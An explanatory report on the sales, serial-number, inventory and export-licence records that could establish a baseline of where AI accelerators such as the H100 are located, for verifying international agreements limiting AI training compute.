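# Records available for reconstructing where AI accelerators were shipped

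## What a baseline of AI chips needs from shipping records

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running artificial-intelligence models in data centres. Examples include NVIDIA's H100 and Google's TPU. Unlike the chips in phones and laptops, these chips specialise in multiplying large grids of numbers and have a large store of fast memory right beside the processor. Developers of leading models use thousands of them.

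Several proposals for international agreements would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. Nobody can check such a limit without knowing where the chips are. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore propose locating the chips at one point in time and then monitoring them. They prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres because scattered sites can share one training run, a secret site may be hard to spot, and only a few companies make the chips. The baseline is the initial inventory of which AI chips exist, where they are and who holds them.

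States in the nuclear non-proliferation treaties declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and inspectors then check the accounts. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that the early inspection system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Declarations of AI chips therefore need to be checked against records that the declaring party did not produce for the declaration, and commercial paperwork is the obvious candidate.

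An error in the baseline would also last. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect most existing chips to come under an agreement through declarations at entry, with searches for the remainder. If the parties track all new production from then on, they need to search only once, at the start, so no later check would catch a chip that the first count missed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens a registry that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction to the accounting of nuclear material. But a new registry would have no record of chips that companies had already sold, so the parties have to trace those through records made for billing, transport, tax or licensing.

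### The register in a draft treaty

The most concrete version of a baseline comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. There Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a full treaty text. Within 120 days of its entry into force, each party would submit a register of its "covered chip clusters", and it would update the register at least every 90 days. For the chips in each cluster the register must give:

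- location
- type
- quantity
- serial numbers or other unique identifiers, "where available"
- the network links between the chips

"Where available" is a significant concession because, without identifiers, an inspector can count chips but cannot tell whether an owner has shown the same ones at two sites.

After the first count, a party to the treaty would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. The treaty's technical body could demand chain-of-custody records, which document each successive holder of a chip. A broken chip would still count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction.

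A cluster counts as covered when its chips have more combined speed or memory than 16 H100s and are either in one place or connected by fast links. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed this threshold by accident. The threshold also follows from the draft's ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Using 8-bit numbers at half of peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second and would take about two years to reach that limit.

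The 120-day deadline looks optimistic by the drafters' own timetable. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding clusters of 16 to 100 would take until the second year. The first register would therefore be on time but lack these small clusters, though the drafters expect most chips to be in the large ones.

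Governments would use shipping records to check what owners report. They would collect several years of sales records from chipmakers and from the companies that assemble chips into servers, and compare them with the declared clusters. Scher and colleagues argue that this gives some protection even against secret state projects, since a classified programme has probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. Smuggling weakens this argument, since by their own estimate smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

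### Counting in H100-equivalents

Chips differ greatly in speed, so the draft counts capacity in a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one NVIDIA H100: 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers. US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long therefore gets no extra credit. For the H100:

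TPP = 989 × 16 = 15,824

The threshold of 16 such chips comes to 16 × 15,824 = 253,184. (Their combined speed is 15,824 TFLOP/s, the same digits as the TPP of a single chip, only because 16 happens to be both the number of chips and the number of bits.)

A hypothetical accelerator with a speed of 2,472.5 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and 240 gigabytes of memory equals 2.5 H100s in speed, since an H100 runs at 989 TFLOP/s. Six of them make 15 H100-equivalents and seven make 17.5, so it takes seven to pass the draft's speed threshold of 16. But the draft also has a memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount 16 H100s hold. Six of the chips hold 1,440 gigabytes, so six already form a covered cluster.

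A total in H100-equivalents cannot be converted back into a number of chips unless the models are known. A total of 15,000 could mean 15,000 H100s or 6,000 of the invented chip, so an inspector counting chips in a server hall could not check the count against that total alone. For the same reason, a shipping record that gives a quantity without naming the model is of limited use for the register.

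### From a wafer in Taiwan to a data centre

According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), outside suppliers, mainly in Asia, carry out every stage of the company's manufacturing. A typical accelerator starts in Taiwan, where the foundry TSMC prints many copies of the processor onto a silicon wafer. A packaging process called CoWoS then mounts the processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which NVIDIA buys from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the finished products. The packaged chip goes onto a circuit board to form a module, and modules go into servers, eight at a time in a common H100 design. Some newer products leave the factory as a whole rack with 72 accelerators inside. "One unit" on a packing list can therefore mean 1, 8 or 72 accelerators.

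*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three routes from there to the customer. Some buyers deal directly with NVIDIA, and others buy from a server builder such as Dell, Super Micro or Lenovo. The third route runs through a few large distributors, including TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, which rarely sell to end customers and instead supply a much larger and looser network of resellers. The table lists the usual paperwork along the way.

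| Handover | Record | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry to packaging line | Wafer-lot and test records | Foundry, packaging firm, chip designer |
| Packaging to module and server assembly | Transfer forms, test logs | Contract manufacturer, chip designer |
| Chip designer to direct customer | Purchase order, commercial invoice | Both parties |
| Server builder or distributor to reseller or end customer | Purchase order, invoice, sometimes a statement of end use | Both parties |
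| Seller to carrier, and across a border | Air waybill or bill of lading; customs filings; an export licence where the law requires one | Carrier, exporter, importer, governments |
| Carrier to data centre | Receiving report, inventory log | Warehouse or site operator |

A chipmaker knows less about where its chips go after the first sale. NVIDIA distinguishes direct customers, who buy from it, from indirect customers, who buy through direct customers. It can only estimate its revenue from indirect customers, using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. Each later seller knows its own buyer but may not know who receives the chips after that. Avellar and Grunewald consider it unworkable to trace every chip through all its sales. They suggest tracing a random sample, mainly to confirm that US companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

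Inventory logs, the last row of the table, matter most for a baseline because they alone record a chip's arrival at the place where it will run. They also have the weakest legal backing. US export rules require companies to keep many kinds of document, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that inventory logs are required only at data centres that hold a special advance authorisation to receive controlled chips. Most other operators presumably keep such logs anyway, since they need to know what they own, but in whatever form suits them.

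### Four meanings of "where"

Suppose a cloud company headquartered in London buys 1,000 accelerators directly from the chipmaker. Its purchasing subsidiary in Dublin receives the invoice. The carrier delivers the accelerators to a warehouse near Rotterdam, where a contractor fits them into racks, and a lorry takes the racks to a data centre in northern Sweden. Such a sale is quite ordinary, and different records of it could place the same 1,000 chips in four different countries.

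| Meaning of "where" | Country in the example | Record that gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Billing location | Ireland | Invoice |
| Shipping location | Netherlands | Air waybill, import filing |
| Headquarters location | United Kingdom | Chipmaker's revenue by region |
| Installation location | Sweden | Data centre's receiving report |

These records are all true, but the register in the draft treaty needs the last one. Anyone working from the invoices would look for the chips in Dublin, and adding the Irish invoices to the Dutch import figures would give a count of 2,000 chips instead of 1,000.

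Indirect sales further obscure where chips went. NVIDIA now assigns revenue to the place where its direct customer is headquartered, and it warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere. If the London company had bought its servers from Dell, NVIDIA would have listed the sale under the United States, even though neither the buyer nor the chips were there.

### Judging a record

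Completeness is the share of chips that a record covers, so it depends on which chips are being counted. A file of everything NVIDIA shipped last year may be complete for NVIDIA but contain none of the accelerators that Huawei made. The treaty register leaves out small holdings by design. Both cover only part of the world stock, which Koopmanschap and Barten, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, put at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That stock is growing quickly, so a record that arrives one quarter late can miss a great many chips. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the third quarter of its fiscal year 2027, more than double that of a year earlier.

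Scher and colleagues give supply-chain records their top mark for international verification at every cluster size the treaty covers. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of export documents as low in effectiveness, because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures, and they expect such checks to work only against opponents of low to moderate sophistication. Both ratings are probably right, because they concern different tasks. A forged invoice can hide where a particular chip went but can't remove it from the maker's production total, so sales records are better at revealing that a country has declared too few chips than at finding the missing ones.

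Granularity is how finely a record identifies the chips. Records range from a quarterly sum of money for a whole region to a serial number in a named rack. The register needs records near the fine end of that range. Coarser records can still serve as an upper bound or a cross-check if the user knows which kind of location they give.

A record's durability is how long it stays available and usable. Scher and colleagues want sales records for the previous few years, which roughly matches the working life of an AI chip. Lists become less accurate as they age, but hardware failure causes little of this. A study that Avellar and Grunewald cite followed 1,056 NVIDIA accelerators at an American supercomputing centre and found that operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. Resale and relocation can have a larger effect, because an owner can move a whole cluster in a week, and an invoice that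 correctly recorded the original delivery will no longer show where the chips are.

These three criteria describe the record itself, but who may see it depends on law and bargaining. Without access, even an excellent record is useless to the person who needs it. US export declarations are open to the Bureau of Industry and Security (the agency that enforces export controls), the Census Bureau and the customs service, but not to the public. Once a foreign company owns the chips, tracking them may require that company's own files, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this is practical without formal cooperation between governments. The draft treaty would also divide access, giving domestic authorities complete sales records while foreign inspectors might only spot-check samples.

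States have accepted more intrusive arrangements than that. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They put the site coordinates and diagrams for the 1991 START I treaty on strategic weapons in a classified side agreement. For AI chips at present, the most detailed records are generally the hardest to access. NVIDIA publishes its revenue by region, but data center operators keep the logs that show which hall a chip is in.

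## Sales and serial-number records held by chipmakers and resellers

Companies that sell AI accelerators keep orders, invoices, delivery addresses, serial-number lists and repair files, whether or not a government asks for them, because they need to track sales, collect payment, deliver goods and check warranties. These records contain much of the information needed for a baseline, but they are scattered among several companies, and each company usually has records of only one or two steps in a chip's route.

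### What each seller writes down

Suppose an Italian university buys four servers, each with eight H100s, from a local reseller. The reseller orders them from a distributor, which orders them from a server builder, which has bought the 32 accelerators from NVIDIA. All four sellers keep an order and an invoice, but their files would typically differ as follows.

| Seller | Buyer in its file | Goods it can identify | What it probably lacks |
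|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Server builder | 32 accelerators, by serial number | Every later buyer |
| Server builder | Distributor | Four servers, and the eight accelerators in each | The university, unless it ships there directly |
| Distributor | Reseller | Four servers | The accelerators' serial numbers |
| Reseller | University | Four servers and a delivery address | The accelerators' serial numbers |

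To locate the 32 accelerators, an investigator starts with NVIDIA's serial numbers, uses the server builder's file to match them to four server numbers, and traces those servers through the distributor to the reseller. Only the server builder's file connects accelerators to servers. Without it, the investigator might have no shared number for matching NVIDIA's list to the reseller's delivery address, even if both were accurate.

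Direct sales are much easier to trace. When a cloud company buys directly from the chipmaker or the server builder, one seller has both the identifiers and the delivery address, although that address may be a warehouse. A company that designs accelerators for its own data centres, as Google does, doesn't invoice an outside customer for the chips it keeps, so an investigator has to rely on the company's inventory records and its suppliers' files.

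Sellers also hold information about their customers. According to Avellar and Grunewald, exporters usually check a buyer by collecting its name, business address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. Some exporters compare these with local business registers. The aim is to find out whether the buyer is a shell company acting for someone under restrictions. These records are less helpful for locating chips, because a business address is normally an office.

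Unlike the other records, warranty and repair files are created after the sale. A claim can connect a serial number with a customer, and perhaps a site, years after the original invoice, but only for hardware that has failed. At the replacement rate of about 0.45% a year that one American supercomputing centre recorded, a site with 2,000 accelerators would produce roughly nine replacements a year. Nine repair records are good evidence that the site is running, but they add no information about the other 1,991 accelerators. Owners of smuggled chips also have a reason to avoid the manufacturer's repair service, so Scher and colleagues include the chip repair trade among the black-market channels that governments would have to watch.

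### From a serial number to a rack

According to NVIDIA (2023), every one of its graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of accelerator it sells) has a visible sticker with a serial number and a bar code. On an H100 card, the sticker is on the rear plate. A warehouse worker can scan the sticker when the card arrives, but once the card is installed, someone may have to open the server to see it.

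The guide therefore also describes how to read the serial number with software. An administrator can use nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line tool, or the server's baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for remote administration. The guide covers the controllers that Dell, HPE and Lenovo use, as well as Redfish, a common standard that lets programs query them. With these methods, a large operator can list thousands of accelerators without sending anyone into the server hall.

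A serial number does not always correspond to a single GPU. In the documentation for nvidia-smi, NVIDIA warns that several GPUs on the same board may share a "board serial number". Each GPU also has a UUID (universally unique identifier), which software can read but which does not appear on any label. Users can also select a GPU in nvidia-smi by its position on the server's internal connections, which changes if a technician moves the GPU, or by an index starting from zero, which may change when the server restarts.

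The UUID is the best of these identifiers for counting chips. Sales and warehouse staff work with the number they can see and scan, so an investigator who starts from their files needs a list that gives both numbers for each accelerator. An operator can produce this list while the accelerators are running, but it is harder to produce once the operator has dismantled the cluster.

Dell's *PowerEdge* support instructions show how a vendor links an accelerator to a server in routine support. A customer reports a faulty GPU and sends nvidia-smi output as proof, but the output does not make clear which card to remove, and the server in Dell's example has ten. Dell's support file for that server lists its GPUs by slot, so the technician can find the right one by searching for the faulty card's serial number. The UUID would also work, but Dell considers the serial number easier to search for.

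A collection of such files would be valuable for a baseline because each file links accelerators to a slot in a particular server. Its coverage would be uneven, however, because customers who never need help may never send a file.

The operator's equipment database or rack map normally records which rack holds each server. A vendor that delivers complete racks can record what it put in each one, but it cannot know where the operator later moves the equipment. Repairs also make the delivery list less accurate. With nine replacements a year, a site of 2,000 accelerators would differ from its list by about 36 serial numbers, or 1.8%, after four years. The difference could be several times larger if technicians replace whole boards of eight. An inspector who finds a few unfamiliar numbers therefore needs the repair file before drawing any conclusion. A difference of 20% would be much harder to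 explain by repairs.

### Labels and identity keys

A printed label is weak evidence of which chip is underneath, because anyone can remove the label. A 2026 US indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald discuss, alleges misuse of serial-number labels.

Newer accelerators have a second identity inside the chip. According to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a technical page from the security company Edgeless Systems, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the fuses of every H100 during production. Fuses are tiny elements of the chip that the manufacturer can set only once. The chip uses the private key, a secret number, to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one, and NVIDIA issues a certificate for each public key to confirm that it belongs to a genuine chip.

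An inspector can use this key to test a chip:

1. The inspector sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number and returns it with its certificate.
3. The inspector checks the signature against the certificate, and the certificate against NVIDIA's own.
4. The inspector also checks that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificate.

The random number must be new for each test, or an operator could replay an earlier answer. A successful test proves that the device holding that key is switched on, but not where the device is or who bought it. To link the key to a sale, the inspector would also need a record from the chipmaker that matches the certificate to a board's serial number.

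Certificates are more useful for identifying the factory that made a device than the customer who received it. NVIDIA describes a certificate chain for the switch trays that connect accelerators in some of its systems. The chain runs from a company-wide root certificate, through an intermediate one at headquarters, to a separate certificate for each manufacturing facility, which the facility uses to certify the devices it makes. The company offers certificate downloads and policies through NVIDIA Device Identity Services, so outsiders can learn how the system works without seeing the sales files, but the service is not a public list of chips and their owners.

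Many chips cannot pass the test. Those in crates or switched-off racks cannot sign anything, and older ones may lack the features it requires. According to Edgeless Systems, the H100 was the first accelerator with comprehensive confidential-computing features (which protect data while the chip is processing it), and NVIDIA's software supported them only from July 2023. An inspector would mostly have to rely on serial numbers and UUIDs for older accelerators.

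The key could also be stolen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the record of hardware security as mixed at best, noting that individual researchers on small budgets have defeated protections from leading companies. It also notes that NVIDIA's GPUs lack a region devoted solely to security. Someone who extracted a key could answer a location check in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart treat this as the main security problem for any location check that depends on such keys.

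One alternative is to recognise a chip by its measured characteristics. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes a method that re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. The method would not depend on a stored secret, but the tests are little evidence yet of how well it would work on fleets of a hundred thousand chips. A fingerprint also has to be matched against an earlier measurement of the same chip, so it could not by itself connect a chip in a data centre today with an invoice from 2023.

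For the near term, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers as a quick screen and then use the key to verify the identity of powered-on chips. This would take longer, but it would also reveal chips whose printed number does not match the identity verified by the key.

### The documentation check

Avellar and Grunewald describe a way to join the various sellers' records for a random sample of exported chips. They compare it to practice in the sustainable-commodities trade, where certification schemes attest that every company in a supply chain meets certain standards. An accredited auditor, the exporter's own compliance staff or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could carry out the check, which would go roughly like this:

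1. The auditor draws the sample and collects the paperwork for each chip, from the manufacturer's contracts and transfer forms to the data centre's intake records.
2. The auditor compares the export licence, or the exception that made one unnecessary, with the export filing, purchase order, invoice and statement of end use. The parties, quantities and destinations should agree.
3. The auditor compares the licence application with the carrier's tracking data and the air waybill, or the bill of lading if the goods went by sea.
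4. Receiving reports and inventory logs should then confirm that the goods reached the licensed recipient and that the quantities match the shipping manifest.

The document check traces chips only as far as their delivery to the recipient. Avellar and Grunewald treat on-site inspection, which compares the documents with the chips at the site, as a separate method. Before a visit, the company would hand over an inventory with serial numbers, a rack map and its receiving logs. Inspectors would then read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and compare the site's totals with BIS's.

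Inspectors can confirm that the right chips are at a site only if they have good records of which chips should be there. Even a rough estimate of the number can be enough to expose a large violation. For example, if a site should have several thousand chips but the building could not hold that many, inspectors can identify the discrepancy without a list of serial numbers.

BIS's shipment figures are an imperfect guide to how many chips a company should have now, because they come from licence applications and export filings, which record all shipments to date and not the present stock. If filings show three deliveries of 1,000 chips each to a company and inspectors count 2,400 in its data centre, the company may have moved the other 600 to a second site, scrapped them or sold them illegally. Inspectors can't tell which from the filings, so they would have to ask for the company's transfer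 and disposal records.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the documentation check as not invasive but low in effectiveness, which in their scheme means that it can flag problems but an adversary with moderate resources, acting alone, can defeat it. They rate on-site inspection as high in effectiveness and invasive. These ratings are based on their judgement rather than on trials. They would pair the documentation check with closer scrutiny of customers to offset some of the risk of forgery and concealed ownership.

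The low mark seems fair for a check that relies only on paperwork, but "not invasive" seems too lenient. Avellar and Grunewald use that label for information that is public or that a company already reports. Invoices and export filings nearly fit that description, but internal transfer forms and receiving logs do not, and a foreign buyer may be unwilling to give them to an American auditor. The last step could also fail for an innocent reason, since a data centre may not have an inventory log.

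BIS has the legal authority to review the documents, but Avellar and Grunewald could not establish how systematically it does so, and they describe it as having a small budget and outdated technology. The accreditation scheme for outside auditors does not yet exist. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that language models could do much of the reading if companies uploaded their documents to a common BIS platform. That would let BIS check a larger sample, although finding that two documents agree would not show whether both were forged.

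### Where the trail thins

The documentation check deliberately leaves out indirect sales, which is a serious gap for a baseline. An investigator could approach the few large distributors without much trouble, but the next set of records is spread across the many small resellers they supply, who operate under many different legal systems.

NVIDIA and the server builders have only a limited legal reason to look further down the supply chain. According to Avellar and Grunewald, they are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. If a transaction shows warning signs, the seller must ask questions and may not avoid the answers to protect itself. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes the duty more strongly, as a requirement for exporters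 to trace end users down the supply chain. But it also finds gaps in enforcement and calls for stricter and more consistent checks on intermediaries.

An exporter's file may contain an end user's name without any confirmation that the chips reached that user. If nothing about the order seemed suspicious, the exporter may have had no reason to check. The chipmaker could also have sold the chips to a server builder months before anyone knew who the end user would be.

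Commenting on earlier cases in TechRadar's *China somehow got its hands on advanced Nvidia chips, despite the sanctions*, Dell said that its distributors and resellers must follow export controls and that it acts on violations it becomes aware of, up to ending the relationship. Super Micro gave a similar assurance. Dell's wording suggests that it may learn of a diversion from outside the company rather than from its own sales records. Daniel Gerkin, a partner at the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, said that it is difficult to keep track of the supply chain from one vendor to the next.

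US export rules still apply when a foreign company resells the chips, but neither civil nor criminal enforcement is a quick way to obtain the company's invoices. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign sellers by itself, while criminal cases require the Department of Justice to obtain an indictment and usually an extradition.

Diversion has been large enough to affect a national count. Epoch AI built a database of allegations from 2024 and 2025 in which the diverted or missing chips add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the computing power that China is thought to have legally imported or made itself. Because some allegations are false or exaggerated and other cases never come to light, Epoch AI adjusts the total in both directions and compares it with a separate estimate from the resale market. Most of these chips presumably have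 sales records, at least from the chipmaker and the first buyer, but an investigator who follows those records will arrive at a company or country that the chips have already left.

### How far sales records and sampling could reach

Scher and colleagues are much more hopeful about sales records. They would ask chip companies, including NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Huawei and smaller ones such as Cerebras and Groq, as well as distributors and server builders. They expect domestic authorities to obtain data on academic purchases easily, so officials would probably find the Italian university's 32 accelerators even if the reseller had lost its file.

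Scher and colleagues base their broader claim, that governments could quickly secure most chips, on how unevenly chips are distributed. Using existing data on AI supercomputers, they assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters hold most of the chips. Governments can find those clusters through mandatory reporting, satellite images and inspections as well as invoices, so the claim does not depend on sales records alone. Sales records matter more for the next group, clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, where domestic authorities would rely heavily on supply-chain tracking.

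For domestic searches, Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain tracking as very useful for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or 16, where authorities cannot rely on it. This is roughly what one would expect from the reseller market, since a domestic official has to find the particular office or laboratory that holds two servers. Foreign inspectors can do more with totals alone, which may be why Scher and colleagues rate the same records higher for international verification.

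Baker and colleagues propose that a verifier check the locations and owners of random samples of chips, rather than trace every chip, from manufacture to destruction. The verifier could exempt people who own small quantities. Inspections would support the paper records, perhaps along with video cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. Baker had already suggested in 2023 that inspectors pick chips at random by their unique identifiers, but the purpose was to look for tampering at known sites.

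*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits would probably catch serious diversion, because a data centre able to train a leading model needs so many chips. It also proposes holding the last company in the chain of custody responsible for a missing chip. Each company would then want a signed record of each chip it passed on, and would have a reason to distrust a buyer who refused to give one.

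Inspectors who sample from a list of declared chips can test whether those chips are where the owner claims, but they will never select an undeclared chip. If they sample from a list of every chip the manufacturers have produced, they may select one that an owner has hidden, and someone must then show them the chip or explain where it went. For this purpose, a complete production list from each chipmaker is more useful than a very detailed file from a few cooperative resellers.

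Avellar and Grunewald disagree with Baker and colleagues largely because they assume different inspection powers. Avellar and Grunewald's documentation check samples direct exports and relies on paper records, and most foreign companies have no duty to cooperate with it. Baker and colleagues assume an agreement that lets a verifier inspect sites and follow new chips from the factory. A forged invoice is then far less useful to a cheat, because inspectors can ask to see the chip itself.

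Chips sold before such an agreement are an intermediate case. Baker and colleagues call them a challenge but write that "perhaps many" could have their locations and owners verified retroactively. Which ones can be verified probably depends on how they were sold. Large direct purchases should be fairly easy to reconstruct. For servers that passed through several small resellers, success will depend on whether each company still has its records.

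### How long the files last

US exporters must keep records of their transactions for five years. Under section 762.6 of the Export Administration Regulations, the period runs from the latest of several events, including the export itself, any known re-export or diversion, and the end of the transaction. An exporter that learns a customer has resold the chips abroad may therefore have to keep its records longer.

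The five-year retention period barely covers the chips now in use. The H100 reached the market in late 2022, so exporters may begin to discard the oldest H100 files in late 2027. The period has already ended for the earliest exports of its predecessor, the A100, which NVIDIA launched in 2020, unless a later event extended it. Most of the sales records that Scher and colleagues want, from the "previous few years", should still exist, but older accelerators may remain in service after companies have lawfully destroyed their sales records.

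Avellar and Grunewald note that the five-year record-keeping rule does not cover inventory logs except at specially authorised data centres, which must also report to BIS twice a year. The rule also generally does not cover sales between two American companies for use in the United States, because these are not exports. Tax and accounting rules require companies to keep records of the amount paid in such sales, but not necessarily the serial numbers.

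It is harder to establish which records companies keep voluntarily, because vendors rarely publish how long they hold serial-number and warranty files. A chipmaker or server builder has a commercial reason to keep these files at least until its warranty and support obligations end, and may want them for longer, for example to study product failure rates. A small reseller has much less use for a delivery address after the customer has paid, and if the reseller closes, there may be nobody left to ask for the file.

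## Export licence files and export declarations

Companies also have to give governments some of this information when chips cross a border, which produces two main records in the United States. An export licence is government permission to send a controlled good to a named recipient for a stated use, and each application leaves a file at BIS. An export declaration is the shipment data that an exporter files with the government, called Electronic Export Information (EEI) in the US. Many shipments need a declaration but no licence. US controls also cover chips that never enter the United States, so some shipments need a licence even though no US declaration is required.

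### What the two records contain

An exporter applies for a licence through SNAP-R, the online portal of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) estimates that an application takes 29.7 minutes to complete and a declaration 3 minutes. The application contains more information about the buyer than the declaration does, but less about the shipment's journey.

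| | Licence application | Export declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Purchaser, any intermediary, ultimate consignee, end user | Exporter, any intermediary, ultimate consignee |
| Use | Specific end use | Only the type of consignee, such as direct consumer or reseller |
| Product | Model number, control category, technical description | Tariff code, control category, short description |
| Amount | Quantity and value requested | Quantity and value in this shipment |
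| Journey | Addresses of the parties | Date, port, carrier, country of ultimate destination |
| Link between them | Licence number, once BIS approves | Licence number, or a code showing why none applies |
| Serial numbers | No field | No field |

A licence application includes the model number, so it can help in counting accelerators in H100-equivalents. An export declaration may not name the model, because its description only has to be detailed enough to support the tariff code. Requiring serial numbers would have a precedent, since US exporters already have to declare the identification number of a used car.

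When BIS approves an application, it can attach conditions, such as forbidding resale, restricting who can use the chips remotely or requiring a report after delivery. A licence normally lasts four years and can cover many shipments, so the quantity it lists is the maximum the exporter may ship under it.

### When a shipment needs a licence

US rules define a controlled accelerator mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). The main category starts at a TPP of 4,800, and an H100 has 15,824. Whether a sale then needs a licence depends on the destination and on where the buyer's parent company is headquartered. Both tests have changed since 2022.

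| From | Effect on licence files |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Fast accelerators with fast links, such as the A100 and H100, need a licence for China |
| 17 November 2023 | Versions with slower links (A800, H800) need one too, as do sales to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam, and to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere |
| April 2025 | NVIDIA's slower H20 needs a licence for China |
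| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce a worldwide requirement adopted in January |
| 15 January 2026 | H200 and MI325X exports to China still need a licence, but BIS stops presuming that it will refuse |
| 19 November 2026 | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil join the list, with an exemption for US companies |

Some of the largest legal sales to China left no licence file. NVIDIA designed the A800 and H800 with slower links so that they fell outside the 2022 rule, and it sold them in China until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to cover them. It then sold the H20, which was slow enough to fall outside the 2023 rule, for more than a year before the government required a licence. An investigator who treated licensed quantities as China's legal imports would miss nearly all of these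 chips.

The period from May 2025 to November 2026 is hard to interpret. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, had replaced the older requirements with a worldwide one. BIS announced that it would not enforce the new rule but did not formally restore the old text. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies have to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

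The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in May 2026 guidance that, since November 2023, a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo has needed a licence for advanced chips even if it takes delivery elsewhere. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* explains that non-enforcement applied only to destinations other than Macau and the embargoed countries, and only to buyers with no parent company in those places. Read literally, those terms covered sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Yet in November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it had authorised sales to one company in each country, up to the equivalent of 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips each. Licence files for the Gulf therefore exist, but a missing file from these eighteen months does not show that a seller broke the law.

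### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and added five countries that the bureau considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can designate more. Malaysia and Singapore are important data-centre locations, so this change should produce many more licence files, but only for chips shipped from now on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes a 30-day allowance for qualifying shipments already in transit.

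Buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent need no licence for these five countries if the exporter reports the transactions. According to Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter piece *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, the reports are monthly and the first cycle starts on 1 December 2026. These reports could become more useful than licences for tracing shipments to American cloud companies, since a monthly record of actual transactions is closer to an inventory than permission to ship over four years.

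Another part of the rule may document chips already in place. Until November, renting computing power to a foreign customer did not count as an export. BIS had taken that position in a 2009 opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein. A Malaysian company could buy accelerators and rent them to a Chinese developer without a licence for either.

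Now a data centre abroad needs a licence if it provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country. That is about 758 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

The rule counts linked sites together, and the requirement also applies when an operator takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face possible export restrictions. Their applications should identify installed clusters that never had a licence file. But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts to show a user, so some large clusters serving Chinese internet companies may still have no licence file.

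### H200 and MI325X exports to China

The January 2026 rule creates the most detailed licence files so far. It applies to accelerators already on sale in the United States that have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because it uses the same processor. AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP limit, at about 20,900.

To get case-by-case review, the applicant must give the Bureau of Industry and Security:

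- the model's speed, memory, link bandwidth and peak power use
- the number of units of that model already shipped to US customers for use in the United States
- evidence that exports to China will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from them
- a description of the recipient's physical security and of how it screens its own customers
- a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places, or with a parent company there

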